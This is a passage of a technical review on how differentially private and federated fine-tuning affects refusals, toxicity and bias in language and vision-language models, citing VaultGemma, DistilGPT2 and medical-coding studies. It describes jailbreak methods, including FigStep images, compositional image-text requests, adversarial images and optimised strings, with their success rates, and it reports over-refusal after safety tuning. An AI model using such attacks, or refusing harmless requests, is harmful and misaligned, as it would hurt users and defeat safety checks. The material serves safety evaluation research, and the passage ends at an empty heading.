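The fall may also be due to less training on harmlessness rather than to privacy. Every run had 100 training steps, so adding privacy pairs left fewer steps for harmlessness examples, which made up half of the data in the first row and about a quarter in the last. But the share of helpfulness examples shrank just as much, and the smaller model's helpfulness score stayed at about 58%.

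### A test that would isolate the effect

A direct federated test would add the starting model to the three-run comparison described earlier, and would use the same clients in each round of every run. Suppose that such a test gave these attack success rates (ASRs), which are invented:

| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% |
| Federated training, no clipping or noise | 20% |
| Federated training with clipping | 14% |
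| Federated training with clipping and noise | 17% |

Here, training on the clients' data adds 15 points, clipping removes 6 and noise adds 3. A study that compared only the first and last models would correctly find that private training makes the model 12 points less safe, and one that compared only the second and last would correctly find that DP makes it 3 points safer. A hospital needs the first comparison to decide whether the new model is safe enough to deploy, and the second to tell whether DP makes it less safe.

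Leaving out the second model, fine-tuned without DP-SGD, would be a serious mistake. If Guo and colleagues had used DP-SGD in their 100-example runs and compared the model only before and after fine-tuning, they might have blamed the noise for a safety collapse that happens without it.

A further run could add the same noise to the starting model without any client data. This would show the effect of the noise alone and use no privacy budget. It might overstate the damage, because no later training would correct the noise.

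The fine-tuned models also need to be compared at the same level of task performance, since a model can look safe because it no longer works. This happened with the noisiest model in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. One way to make the comparison is to save each model at several points during training and plot ASR against the task score. If the private model has an ASR of 10% when it finds 80% of the medical terms in a set of notes, it should be compared with the ordinary model at the point where that model also finds 80%. Comparing the models after equal numbers of steps is still useful, because it shows what a hospital would get by switching DP on and changing nothing else.

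### Gibberish, judges and over-refusal

Counting a noisy model's gibberish as safe or as a successful attack can distort a test, and so can excluding it. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers 20, and noise then garbles ten of the harmful answers but none of the refusals. The refusal rate among readable outputs rises from 80% to 89%, although the model refuses the same requests as before. This could easily happen, since a refusal is often one sentence and a harmful answer may be a page long, which gives noise more chances to garble it. The safest approach is to report refusals, harmful answers and gibberish as separate shares of all prompts.

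Even a specialised judge model can be far off. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used WildGuard, a model that labels whether an answer is a refusal. According to WildGuard, their models failed to refuse 52.8% of jailbreak prompts, but the team corrected this to 27.8% after checking its labels against human ones.

If the whole error came from missed refusals, WildGuard missed about a third of them. This would shrink any measured difference between two models by a third, so a true gap of 3 points would look like 2. The error might also vary between models. A private model could phrase its refusals less conventionally than an ordinary one, and WildGuard would then miss more of them. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

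Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts. If noise made a medical chatbot refuse everything that mentions overdoses, it would not help a parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. Chang and colleagues' full prompt set included 1,774 harmless prompts, many from tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. A private model should answer about as many of these as the starting model does.

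### How many prompts and how many runs?

AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose that an ordinary model answers 5% of them harmfully and a private model 8%, or 26 and 42 prompts. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/520 + 0.08 × 0.92/520) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The observed difference of 3 points is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence. For a difference of 1 point, the test would be nearly useless.

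Comparing the models prompt by prompt can make a difference in their failure rates easier to detect. Suppose both models fail on the same 22 prompts, the ordinary model alone fails on another 4, and the private model alone fails on another 20. Only the 24 prompts where the results differ affect the comparison. The difference of 16 failures has a standard error of about √24, or 4.9, so it is more than three standard errors from zero. If each model had the same total number of failures but they shared only 2, the private model alone would fail on 40 prompts and the ordinary model alone on 24. The difference would still be 16, but that would be only two standard errors.

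Models from the same starting point may well fail on many of the same prompts. Chang and colleagues took 75 base models with a billion parameters each and gave two copies of each the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. The failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.98 between two models with the same base, and 0.81 between models whose bases came from separate training runs on the same data.

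Using more prompts can't remove the differences between training runs, though. The order of the examples alone accounted for 19% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse. Together with the paper's other figures, this suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs that differ only in this order. This estimate is rough because the figures are on slightly different scales.

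With that much variation, one private run and one ordinary run on 520 prompts would give a standard error of about 3.2 points for the difference between them, so a difference between 5% and 8% (3 points) would be less than one standard error. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to about 2 points. The variation may be smaller for models that rarely fail, but privacy noise could make it larger. Chang and colleagues also cite *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* for the finding that a model's harmfulness changes with the random seed of harmless fine-tuning.

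Repeating the training from one aligned model doesn't show whether the result applies to other models. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates, fixed texts that an attacker wraps around a harmful request. The most effective template stayed the same in 67% of pairs of models when they repeated only the safety training, but in 27% when the base model came from a new training run. If private training seems to protect one Llama model against a particular jailbreak, a hospital that uses a different model would have to repeat the test on its own model.

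## Does private training make language models more toxic or biased?

Private fine-tuning made one small language model more toxic, especially after prompts about women. A model that Google trained privately from the start showed weaker stereotypes than similar models, probably in part because it learned less overall. Whether private training looks harmful also depends on the measure, because some bias scores improve when a model gets worse at its task.

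### Why rare groups lose more accuracy

Clipping and noise reduce a model's accuracy more on rare groups than on common ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone gave 93% on 8s, so most of the loss came from the combination.

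A batch of 256 images contained about 2.3 eights and 28 of each common digit. With a clipping norm of 1, the eights could add at most 2.3 to the summed gradient in any direction, while a common digit could add up to 28. The noise in each direction had a standard deviation of 0.8, so the signal from the eights was at most 3 times the noise, while the signal from a common digit could be up to 35 times the noise.

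Clipping also removed more of the eights' gradient. After 60 passes, the eights' average gradient still had a length of 110, while the common digits' gradients had a length of about 11. Clipping both to a length of 1 kept less than 1% of the eights' gradient and about 9% of the common digits'.

In their federated experiment, they trained a small next-word predictor on Reddit posts from 80,000 users, with 100 users in each round. Overall accuracy was about 18% with or without DP, but the private model used fewer different words and was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. They did not measure toxicity or stereotypes in this experiment.

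The same mechanism could make a language model more biased. If most sentences about engineers mention men, a private model might learn that pattern and miss the exceptions.

### Fine-tuning DistilGPT2 on Wikipedia

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested this on DistilGPT2, a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text for three passes, without federation. Each model then completed 468 prompts about men and 468 matching prompts about women, such as "The woman should work as a". A classifier scored the toxicity of the results:

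| Model | Prompts about men | Prompts about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Private, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| Private, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 |
| Private, ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut toxicity by about two thirds, presumably because the encyclopedia articles used for training are rarely toxic. Private fine-tuning lost that benefit, as one would expect if the model learned less. But toxicity after prompts about women rose above its level before fine-tuning, which learning less can't explain. The noise added for privacy may have damaged the model, or the text it did learn may have made it more toxic.

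In the table, the gap grows as ε rises and privacy weakens. But Srivastava and colleagues found that bias generally fell as ε rose across their six measures of gender bias, with some spikes they attributed to randomness in training. The table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so we can't tell from it how the gap depends on ε.

The batch size was 16, very small for private training. If training changed all 82 million weights with a noise multiplier of 0.5 (an assumed value), the noise added at each step would be about 280 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. The private models predicted text worse, with a perplexity of 30 to 35 compared with about 20 after ordinary fine-tuning, and their long completions contained nonsense. Some of the toxicity may therefore come from garbled text, and might not appear in a run with a larger batch.

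A second test used StereoSet, a set of sentences that come in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the stereotypical version a higher probability:

| Model | Stereotypical version preferred |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.3% |
| Private, ε = 3 | 60.1% |
| Private, ε = 10 | 58.4% |
| Private, ε = 20 | 58.2% |

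On this test, the private models were more biased than the one trained without privacy, but no more biased than the model they all started from. Private training only weakened the reduction in bias that came from training on Wikipedia text.

### Adding a swapped copy of each sentence

Srivastava and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with counterfactual data augmentation. They swapped gendered words using a list of 124 pairs, so for a sentence such as "He works as a doctor", they added "She works as a doctor" to the training data. The model was then trained on both versions equally often.

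In one experiment at ε = 50, the average difference in toxicity between the two completions of each prompt pair was 0.027 without DP, 0.098 with DP, and 0.065 with DP and augmentation. Augmentation with the swapped sentences therefore removed about half of the increase. The training text in this experiment already had some of its gendered words swapped, so the result may differ on ordinary text.

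This measure can also rise without any gender bias, because it ignores which completion in a pair is more toxic. Suppose a model produces toxic text at random, regardless of gender. If 3% of its completions are toxic, about 6% of pairs contain exactly one toxic completion, and if 10% are toxic, 18% of pairs do. The gaps in the earlier table don't have this problem, since they compare the averages for men and women.

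They also varied the share of data they augmented, using five levels from none to all. DP increased bias less when they augmented more of the data. The correlation was −0.97 for how often the model mentioned men or women after neutral prompts, −0.73 for links between gender and occupation, −0.71 for toxicity and −0.28 for sentiment. With only five levels, the last three correlations could easily be due to chance.

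Augmentation can also weaken the privacy guarantee. It makes one person's record appear twice, and if DP-SGD clips the two copies separately, that person's guarantee can weaken from ε to 2ε. Clipping each pair as a single unit would avoid this. Both points are inferences from the definition of DP. In hospital data, swapping words can also make records false, for example by turning a pregnant woman into a pregnant man.

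### Toxicity classifiers at different privacy budgets

Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, studied classifiers that detect toxic comments. They trained the last layers of BERT, an older language model, on two datasets. Jigsaw had about 216,500 training comments, and a hate-speech dataset from UC Berkeley had about 27,000.

Their main measure was AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5. All the results are averages over three runs:

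| ε | AUC, Jigsaw | AUC, Berkeley | Share of hateful comments found, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.946 | 0.855 | 62% |
| 9 | 0.920 | 0.813 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.814 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.886 | 0.802 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.872 | 0.790 | 37% |

Most of the AUC loss occurred by ε = 9 on the smaller Berkeley dataset, but at stricter privacy budgets on Jigsaw.

To measure bias, Islam and colleagues computed AUC separately for comments that mention men, women, transgender people, and white, Black and Asian people. They also computed it for toxic comments about a group together with harmless comments about everyone else, and for harmless comments about the group together with toxic comments about everyone else. Most of these scores fell by 0.03 to 0.11 at ε = 0.5, and the researchers conclude that DP makes the classifiers more biased.

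But the classifiers got worse for everyone, and scores for the six groups fell by about as much as the overall score. On Jigsaw, overall AUC fell by 0.074, while the group averages fell by 0.057, 0.068 and 0.069 on the three measures. On Berkeley, overall AUC fell by 0.065, and the group averages fell by 0.057, 0.049 and 0.073.

With private training, some gaps between groups grew and others shrank. On Jigsaw, the AUC gap between comments about Black and Asian people grew from 0.077 to 0.142, while the gap between comments about men and transgender people shrank from 0.098 to 0.010. Comments about transgender people were among the rarest in training, yet their AUC fell by only 0.008, which doesn't fit the idea that the smallest groups always lose most. But the test set had only 26 toxic comments about transgender people and 21 about Asian people, so these numbers are uncertain.

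Private training also affected demographic parity differently on the two datasets. Demographic parity compares how often a classifier flags comments about a group with how often it flags other comments. It got worse by 2 to 3 points on Jigsaw and improved by 4 to 11 points on Berkeley. The likely reason is that the private classifiers flagged more comments on Jigsaw, up from 13.8% to 15.3% at ε = 0.5, and fewer on Berkeley, down from 22.7% to 15.5%. Flagging fewer comments can shrink the gap between groups, since a classifier that flags nothing has perfect parity.

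These results matter for chatbots if a hospital privately trains its own filter to block toxic output. At ε = 0.5, such a filter might treat groups more equally by one measure but miss far more hateful text.

### Assigning codes to hospital records

A study of medical coding comes closest to the hospitals' own data. Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?*, fine-tuned two medical language models, GatorTron and Meditron-7B, to assign 50 common diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries. They had 8,066 hospital admissions for training and a privacy budget of ε = 9.97. Recall is the share of correct codes that the model finds:

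| Model | F1, ordinary | F1, private | Recall gap between men and women, ordinary | Recall gap, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 73.6% | 27.2% | 0.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Meditron | 67.3% | 30.8% | 0.4 points | 3.6 points |

Both private models found a smaller share of the correct codes for women than for men. With private GatorTron, recall was 20% for men and 16% for women. Women are presumably not a tiny minority of hospital patients, so group size alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

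The results by ethnicity were mixed. The difference between the highest and lowest F1 scores among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients grew from 2 to 7 points with GatorTron and shrank from 5 to 2 points with Meditron.

The gaps are small next to the overall loss of more than 36 points, and a hospital couldn't use either private model for coding. The amount of noise is also unclear. Dadsetan and colleagues give a noise multiplier of 0.05, but under the usual definition, one record could shift a sum by 20 times the standard deviation of the added noise. That can't give ε = 9.97 over a full training run, so the published value is probably an error or follows a different definition.

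### VaultGemma, a model trained privately from the start

The studies of DistilGPT2, toxicity classifiers and medical coding added DP to models that others had already trained without it. In *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), a Google team used DP-SGD for all of pretraining, the stage when a model learns language from a huge body of text. VaultGemma has a billion parameters and learned from the same data mixture as Gemma 2, Google's earlier family of open models.

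VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A document could appear up to seven times in the data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Memorisation tests with about a million training samples found no copied text in VaultGemma's output, but found some in the output of every other Gemma model tested.

VaultGemma probably received far less noise per step, relative to its gradients, than DistilGPT2 did. Its average batch held about 518,000 sequences, and its noise multiplier was 0.61. The norm of the noise in each step was therefore less than 4% of the clipping norm, even though training changed a billion weights.

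VaultGemma is still much weaker than recent models. It answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while Gemma 3 1B answered 39.8% and an older GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 6.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, Gemma 3 1B 61.0% and GPT-2 47.9%. Ramesh and colleagues found that VaultGemma and the large GPT-2 both wrote less accurate articles than the other Gemma models.

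### Four kinds of bias test

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma with two models trained without DP, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma, while Gemma 2 2B is from the same family but twice as large. Neither matches VaultGemma in both size and training data.

**Sentence scoring.** These tests compare the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and a score of 50 means no preference:

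| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nine kinds of bias | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, grammar doesn't settle the pronoun | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, grammar settles the pronoun | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma had the weakest stereotypes on four of the five tests. WinoBias uses sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to a person with a certain job. VaultGemma preferred the stereotypical pronoun 61.6% of the time on one half of WinoBias, so it still associated jobs with gender despite its near-perfect score of 50.3 on the other half.

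**Text completion.** Each model continued prompts about different groups from two sets, BOLD and HolisticBias. Classifiers rated the text for regard (how positively it portrays the group) and sentiment. The table shows the average gap between groups in percentage points:

| Measure | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regard, men and women, BOLD | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Regard, white and Black people, BOLD | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
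| Regard, men and women, HolisticBias | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| Regard, white and Black people, HolisticBias | 3.37 | 4.28 | 4.95 |
| Sentiment, men and women, BOLD | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
| Sentiment, white and Black people, BOLD | 3.09 | 2.80 | 3.81 |
| Sentiment, men and women, HolisticBias | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment, white and Black people, HolisticBias | 1.73 | 1.68 | 2.12 |

VaultGemma had the smallest gap on three of the four regard tests and on none of the sentiment tests. It also produced the least toxic text on HolisticBias:

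| Prompts about | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Women | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| White people | 2.2% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Black people | 3.0% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

On BOLD, less than 0.5% of every model's text was toxic, which is too little for a useful comparison.

In the tabular classification test, the models read a person's details as text and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. With four balanced examples in the prompt, VaultGemma was right 54.3% of the time, Gemma 3 66.3% and Gemma 2 64.7%. The gap between the shares of white and Black people predicted to be high earners was 3 points for VaultGemma, 8 for Gemma 3 and 7 for Gemma 2. VaultGemma's smaller gap isn't good evidence of fairness, because a model that guesses at random would have almost no gap.

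All three models stayed close to 50% accuracy on most of the tests of reoffending and credit risk. On the credit test with eight examples, VaultGemma's accuracy was 0% and its fairness gaps were all zero, which would look like a perfect result in a table that showed only fairness scores. The model may have given no usable answers, perhaps because the prompt was longer than the 1,024 tokens it trained on (an inference).

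BBQ is a question-answering test about people from different groups, with three answer choices per question. When the text contained the answer, VaultGemma chose correctly 31% to 36% of the time across four categories, about the rate expected from guessing. Gemma 3 scored 34% to 41% and Gemma 2 scored 45% to 50%. When the text didn't contain the answer, all three models chose stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers about equally often, with stereotype scores between 46 and 52. Tenorio and colleagues conclude that BBQ doesn't suit base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. But Gemma 2 did clearly better than chance, so its balanced answers are somewhat more informative than VaultGemma's.

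### Did VaultGemma become fairer or just learn less?

Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP smooths the model's probabilities and weakens its stereotypes. A sentence test detects small changes in those probabilities, while the gaps measured in generated text also depend on how the model picks each word and how a classifier rates the result. This may explain why lower stereotype scores didn't reliably lead to smaller gaps in the output.

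Smoothing can't fully explain the fall in VaultGemma's stereotype scores. The score depends only on which sentence is more probable, not on how much more probable it is, so flattening the probabilities without reordering them would leave it unchanged. VaultGemma must have ranked some of the sentences differently.

Weaker language ability could produce that change. A model that has never learned which jobs people associate with women will choose between two sentences for unrelated reasons, so its score will tend towards 50. In StereoSet, Gemma 2 2B was the best of the three at telling meaningful sentences from unrelated ones, and it also had the strongest stereotypes.

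DistilGPT2, a weak model trained without DP, provides a rough check. It scored 60.2 on StereoSet before Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned it. VaultGemma averages about 61 on the gender, race and religion items of the missing-word test, compared with 64 for Gemma 3 and 66 for Gemma 2. VaultGemma was therefore about as biased as a weak model without DP. This is only suggestive, because the two teams may have selected and scored the sentences somewhat differently. A better test would use a non-private model with the same size, data and language ability as VaultGemma.

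VaultGemma's privacy guarantee doesn't imply weaker stereotypes either, because it limits the effect of any one training sequence, and a model learns a stereotype from a very large number of sequences.

### Why pretraining and fine-tuning gave different results

Learning less from the training data has opposite effects on stereotypes in pretraining and fine-tuning. A model starts pretraining with no stereotypes, so it should pick up fewer if it learns less from the web. DistilGPT2 already had stereotypes when fine-tuning began, and learning less from Wikipedia left more of them in place. This explains the StereoSet results in both studies, but not the rise in DistilGPT2's toxicity after prompts about women.

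The two teams' explanations are harder to reconcile. Srivastava and colleagues think DP keeps a model from learning the rare exceptions to a stereotype, which makes it more biased. Tenorio and colleagues think DP weakens the common associations behind the stereotype, which makes the model less biased. Both effects could occur at different noise levels. If 90% of the sentences about nurses mention women, a model trained with moderate noise might learn that pattern and miss the other 10%, while a model trained with more noise might learn neither. No study has varied the noise widely enough on one model to test this.

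An aligned chat model that learns less from fine-tuning might keep the reductions in toxicity and bias from its safety training, just as it might keep its refusals. The experiments can't test this because they used base models and classifiers without safety alignment. All but the Reddit experiment also used pooled data.

The effect on a small group may depend on how its members are distributed across clients. Suppose one of 20 hospitals treats nearly all the patients who speak a certain language. Client-level clipping limits the size of that hospital's update, so if the update is unusually large, the group loses influence. If the same patients were spread evenly over the 20 hospitals, every update would reflect a little of their data, and clipping wouldn't reduce their influence more than other patients'. Two federations with the same patients and the same ε could therefore train models with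 different levels of bias.

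## What is known about vision-language models?

As with text-only models, no published study seems to have measured a vision-language model's refusals before and after private fine-tuning. None seems to have done so for federated fine-tuning without DP either. One model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, has been used in both a private training experiment and a refusal test, but different teams ran them, and the refusal test used the model as Meta released it.

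### The parts of a vision-language model

Most vision-language models (VLMs) have three parts:

1. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. Many VLMs use a version of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions.
2. A connector converts those vectors into a form that the language model can use. It may be a single matrix or a small network.
3. A language model takes in the converted image and the user's text, and writes the answer. It is often a chat model that already had safety training.

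A few VLMs, such as Fuyu, have no separate image encoder and feed pieces of the image to the language model directly.

Fine-tuning usually changes only some of these parts. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, a 2026 paper on safety training, follows a common recipe from the LLaVA family of open VLMs by freezing the image encoder and training the language model with LoRA. The updates therefore go into the part that learned to refuse.

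A developer can also train only the connector. Text-only questions never pass through the connector, so the model would answer or refuse them exactly as before. Its refusals may change for questions with images, because the retrained connector changes what the language model receives. Both points are inferences from the model's structure.

### How images carry harmful requests

An attacker can put the harmful part of a request in the image, where a model that learned to refuse harmful text prompts may not recognise it. The FigStep attack pairs an image of a harmful heading above an empty numbered list with a text prompt asking the model to fill in the list. In *REVAL* (2025), a broad evaluation of VLMs, FigStep succeeded more than 89% of the time on average. Its lowest success rate was 44%, against GPT-4o.

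*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) studies requests whose image and text are harmful only in combination. For example, a user might send a photo of a medicine bottle and ask how much of the medicine someone wouldn't notice in their tea.

Attackers can also alter an image's pixels to make a particular model comply. *How Many Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) found that such images made toxic output 2.1 times as likely on the three models the images were built for. Across all the models tested, the increase was only about 5%.

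*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) argues that a vision-language model's refusals depend on how the software attaches the image and on image properties unrelated to the request. A comparison of a model before and after private training should therefore use the same images and software.

### Does vision training weaken a language model's refusals?

Tu and colleagues also tested whether turning a chat model into a VLM makes it less safe. They gave 100 harmful instructions, as text, to four language models and to the LLaVA models built from them. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. In a second test, they used each model's own gradients to find a string of text that makes it comply. The table gives the ASR before and after vision training:

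| Language model | Plain requests | With an optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v0, 7B | 2% → 20% | 95% → 98% |
| Vicuna v1.5, 7B | 2% → 6% | 98% → 98% |
| Vicuna v1.5, 13B | 1% → 1% | 94% → 97% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 0% → 0% | 23% → 86% |
| Average | 1.3% → 6.8% | 77.5% → 94.8% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that vision-language training weakens the safety of aligned language models, which they attribute to the lack of safety examples in nearly all vision-language datasets. But one of the four models accounts for most of the change in each average, and two didn't change at all on plain requests.

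The Llama 2 result is the most worrying for a hospital. After vision training, the model still refused every plain request, so a simple test would have shown no loss of safety, but it had lost most of its resistance to optimised strings. Strings that worked on the vision version never worked on the original language model. Tu and colleagues describe LLaVA as tuned on all its parameters, so these results may overstate the effect of training a small adapter.

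These models are old, and newer work has found a different weakness. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared question answering with grounding, in which a model points to something in the image instead of describing it. Before safety tuning, the model refused 78.0% of harmful requests from the VLSU test set in question answering but only 9.7% in grounding. After tuning on safety examples, it refused 92.9% in question answering and 96.5% in grounding. The original refusals evidently didn't carry over well to a new kind of output. A hospital that trains a model to mark tumours on scans should therefore also test whether the model refuses harmful requests when asked to mark images.

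Safety tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often. The same paper cites results in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21.0% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench before safety tuning and 95.0% after training on VLGuard, a curated safety dataset.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) claims that further training on narrow data can erode the safety of a finished VLM, which is closer to the 2023 finding. Most hospital fine-tuning would be narrow in this sense.

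### Federated training without privacy noise

*FedVLMBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for federated fine-tuning of VLMs. It covers two architectures, one that follows LLaVA 1.5 and combines a CLIP encoder with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and another, Show-O, that has no separate image encoder. For the LLaVA-style model, the team compared training the connector alone, the language model alone (with LoRA), both at once, and one after the other.

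Four of the six datasets each have a single task: classifying aircraft, captioning science images, answering questions about medical images, and locating organs on chest scans. The other two give each client a different task, such as question answering at one hospital and report writing at another.

On the medical questions, with three clients whose data were evenly mixed, a two-layer connector gave these accuracies:

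| Trained part | Pooled data | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Connector only | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| Language model only | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Both at once | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Connector, then language model | 83.0% | 81.1% |

In the federated runs, training only the connector scored 4 percentage points lower than training the connector and the language model together. That loss might be acceptable in exchange for leaving the language model's weights unchanged. Zheng and colleagues already recommend prioritizing the connector for classification and detection.

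Privacy noise would complicate the choice of which parameters to train. The two-layer connector has about 11.8 million parameters, while rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer of this Llama model would have about 2.3 million. Since the length of DP noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, the connector's noise would be more than twice as long. A single-matrix connector, with about 2.4 million parameters, would avoid most of the extra noise, but it scored only 72.6% when trained alone in the federated setting. These noise comparisons are inferred from the model sizes, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test them.

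FedVLMBench protects privacy only by keeping the data with each client. Its five algorithms (FedAvg, FedProx, FedAvgM, FedYogi and FedAdam) differ in how they combine or steer the clients' updates, and none uses DP. The metrics are accuracy, similarity to reference captions, and overlap between the predicted and correct image regions, so a model that never refuses harmful requests could still score well on all of them.

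Tran et al. (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Prompt Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, add differential privacy to federated training. Clients train prompts, which are learned inputs to the model, and the method adds noise to both the local prompts and the shared one. The reported aims are to balance personalisation against generalisation and to limit the accuracy lost to noise, and they do not concern refusals.

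### A failure at 11 billion parameters

In the 2026 workshop paper *Bigger Is Not Better Under Differential Privacy*, Su, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two VLMs, Google's PaliGemma 3B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, with LoRA and DP-SGD but without federation. They set ε to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 by changing the amount of noise, and kept the data, number of passes, batch size, clipping norm and all other settings fixed.

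PaliGemma trained stably at every ε, and its performance stayed close to its level without differential privacy. Llama's loss stayed high and flat at every ε, and its scores collapsed on metrics that count words shared with a reference text. Its BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, fell much less. The paper's abstract gives no scores, so the size of PaliGemma's performance gap is unclear.

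Su and colleagues describe the larger model as limited by optimisation, meaning training failed to reduce the loss. A looser ε didn't help, so they suggest that models of this size may need other measures to keep private training stable.

Too much noise is unlikely to fully explain why Llama didn't learn at ε = 1,000 when PaliGemma did at ε = 1. For a run of 1,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, raising ε from 1 to 1,000 would cut the noise multiplier σ only about tenfold, from about 1.5 to between 0.1 and 0.2. If the two models shared a batch size and clipping norm, PaliGemma got about ten times as much noise in each coordinate as Llama. Llama's adapter would need about 100 times as many parameters as PaliGemma's for its total noise vector to have the same norm.

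The settings that stayed fixed are more plausible causes. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, found that using one clipping norm and batch size across tasks can hurt performance, and that a larger clipping norm works better under strong privacy, although current theory recommends a smaller one. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?*, fine-tuned image classifiers privately and found that noise could badly degrade the classifiers' internal features when the settings were poorly chosen, but had limited effect when they were chosen well.

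Two VLMs can need different training settings even without differential privacy. *Compositional Unalignment* gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same safety training, but Qwen's training diverged at a learning rate of 0.00002, so the team had to halve the rate. Llama may likewise have needed a different learning rate or clipping norm than Su and colleagues used.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. The PaliGemma model was a pretrained model meant for further tuning, whereas the Llama model was already a chat model, and the two connect images to text differently. With only one model of each size, any of these differences could explain the result.

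Results from text-only models give some reason to doubt that size itself was the problem. Yu and colleagues found that larger GPT-2 models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, did better under private fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) found the same advantage, given suitable settings. For training from scratch, Ramesh and colleagues cite scaling laws in which privacy lowers the best model size from about 10¹⁰ parameters to about 10⁸, for a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations. But those laws concern how best to use a fixed amount of computation, and Su and colleagues started from pretrained models.

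Private training can also work with images. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (2024) trained a captioning model from scratch at ε = 8, and its image features were useful for other tasks, but it used 233 million images, far more than most hospitals have.

Two more technical explanations are possible. The first is that noise in LoRA can grow uncontrollably depending on how an update is split between its two matrices, as Wang and Zhang argue in *PRISM*. The second is a software fault. In *The DP-LoRA silent corruption*, the blogger imranahamed describes private LoRA runs in which changing ε made no visible difference because the adapter's weights had never moved from their starting values. This is one anecdote, and nothing shows that Su and colleagues had the same fault. But a result that doesn't vary with ε is a good reason to compare the adapter before and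 after training, which takes only a minute.

### Did the larger model break, or just not learn?

The answer matters for refusals, and Llama's scores are compatible with either answer. Suppose the reference caption is "A dog runs along the beach" and the model writes "The image shows a brown puppy playing by the sea." The two captions share few words but have similar meanings. A chat model that had learned nothing from the training data would keep describing images in its own style, so it would get a high loss, low word overlap and a decent BERTScore. Its refusals might also be intact.

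But BERTScore can be fairly high even for loosely related sentences, so a damaged model might get similar scores. Scoring the original Llama on the same captions would help tell these cases apart. If the private model scored about as well as the original, it probably just hadn't learned, but if it scored much worse, something had damaged it.

### How often Llama-3.2-11B-Vision refuses

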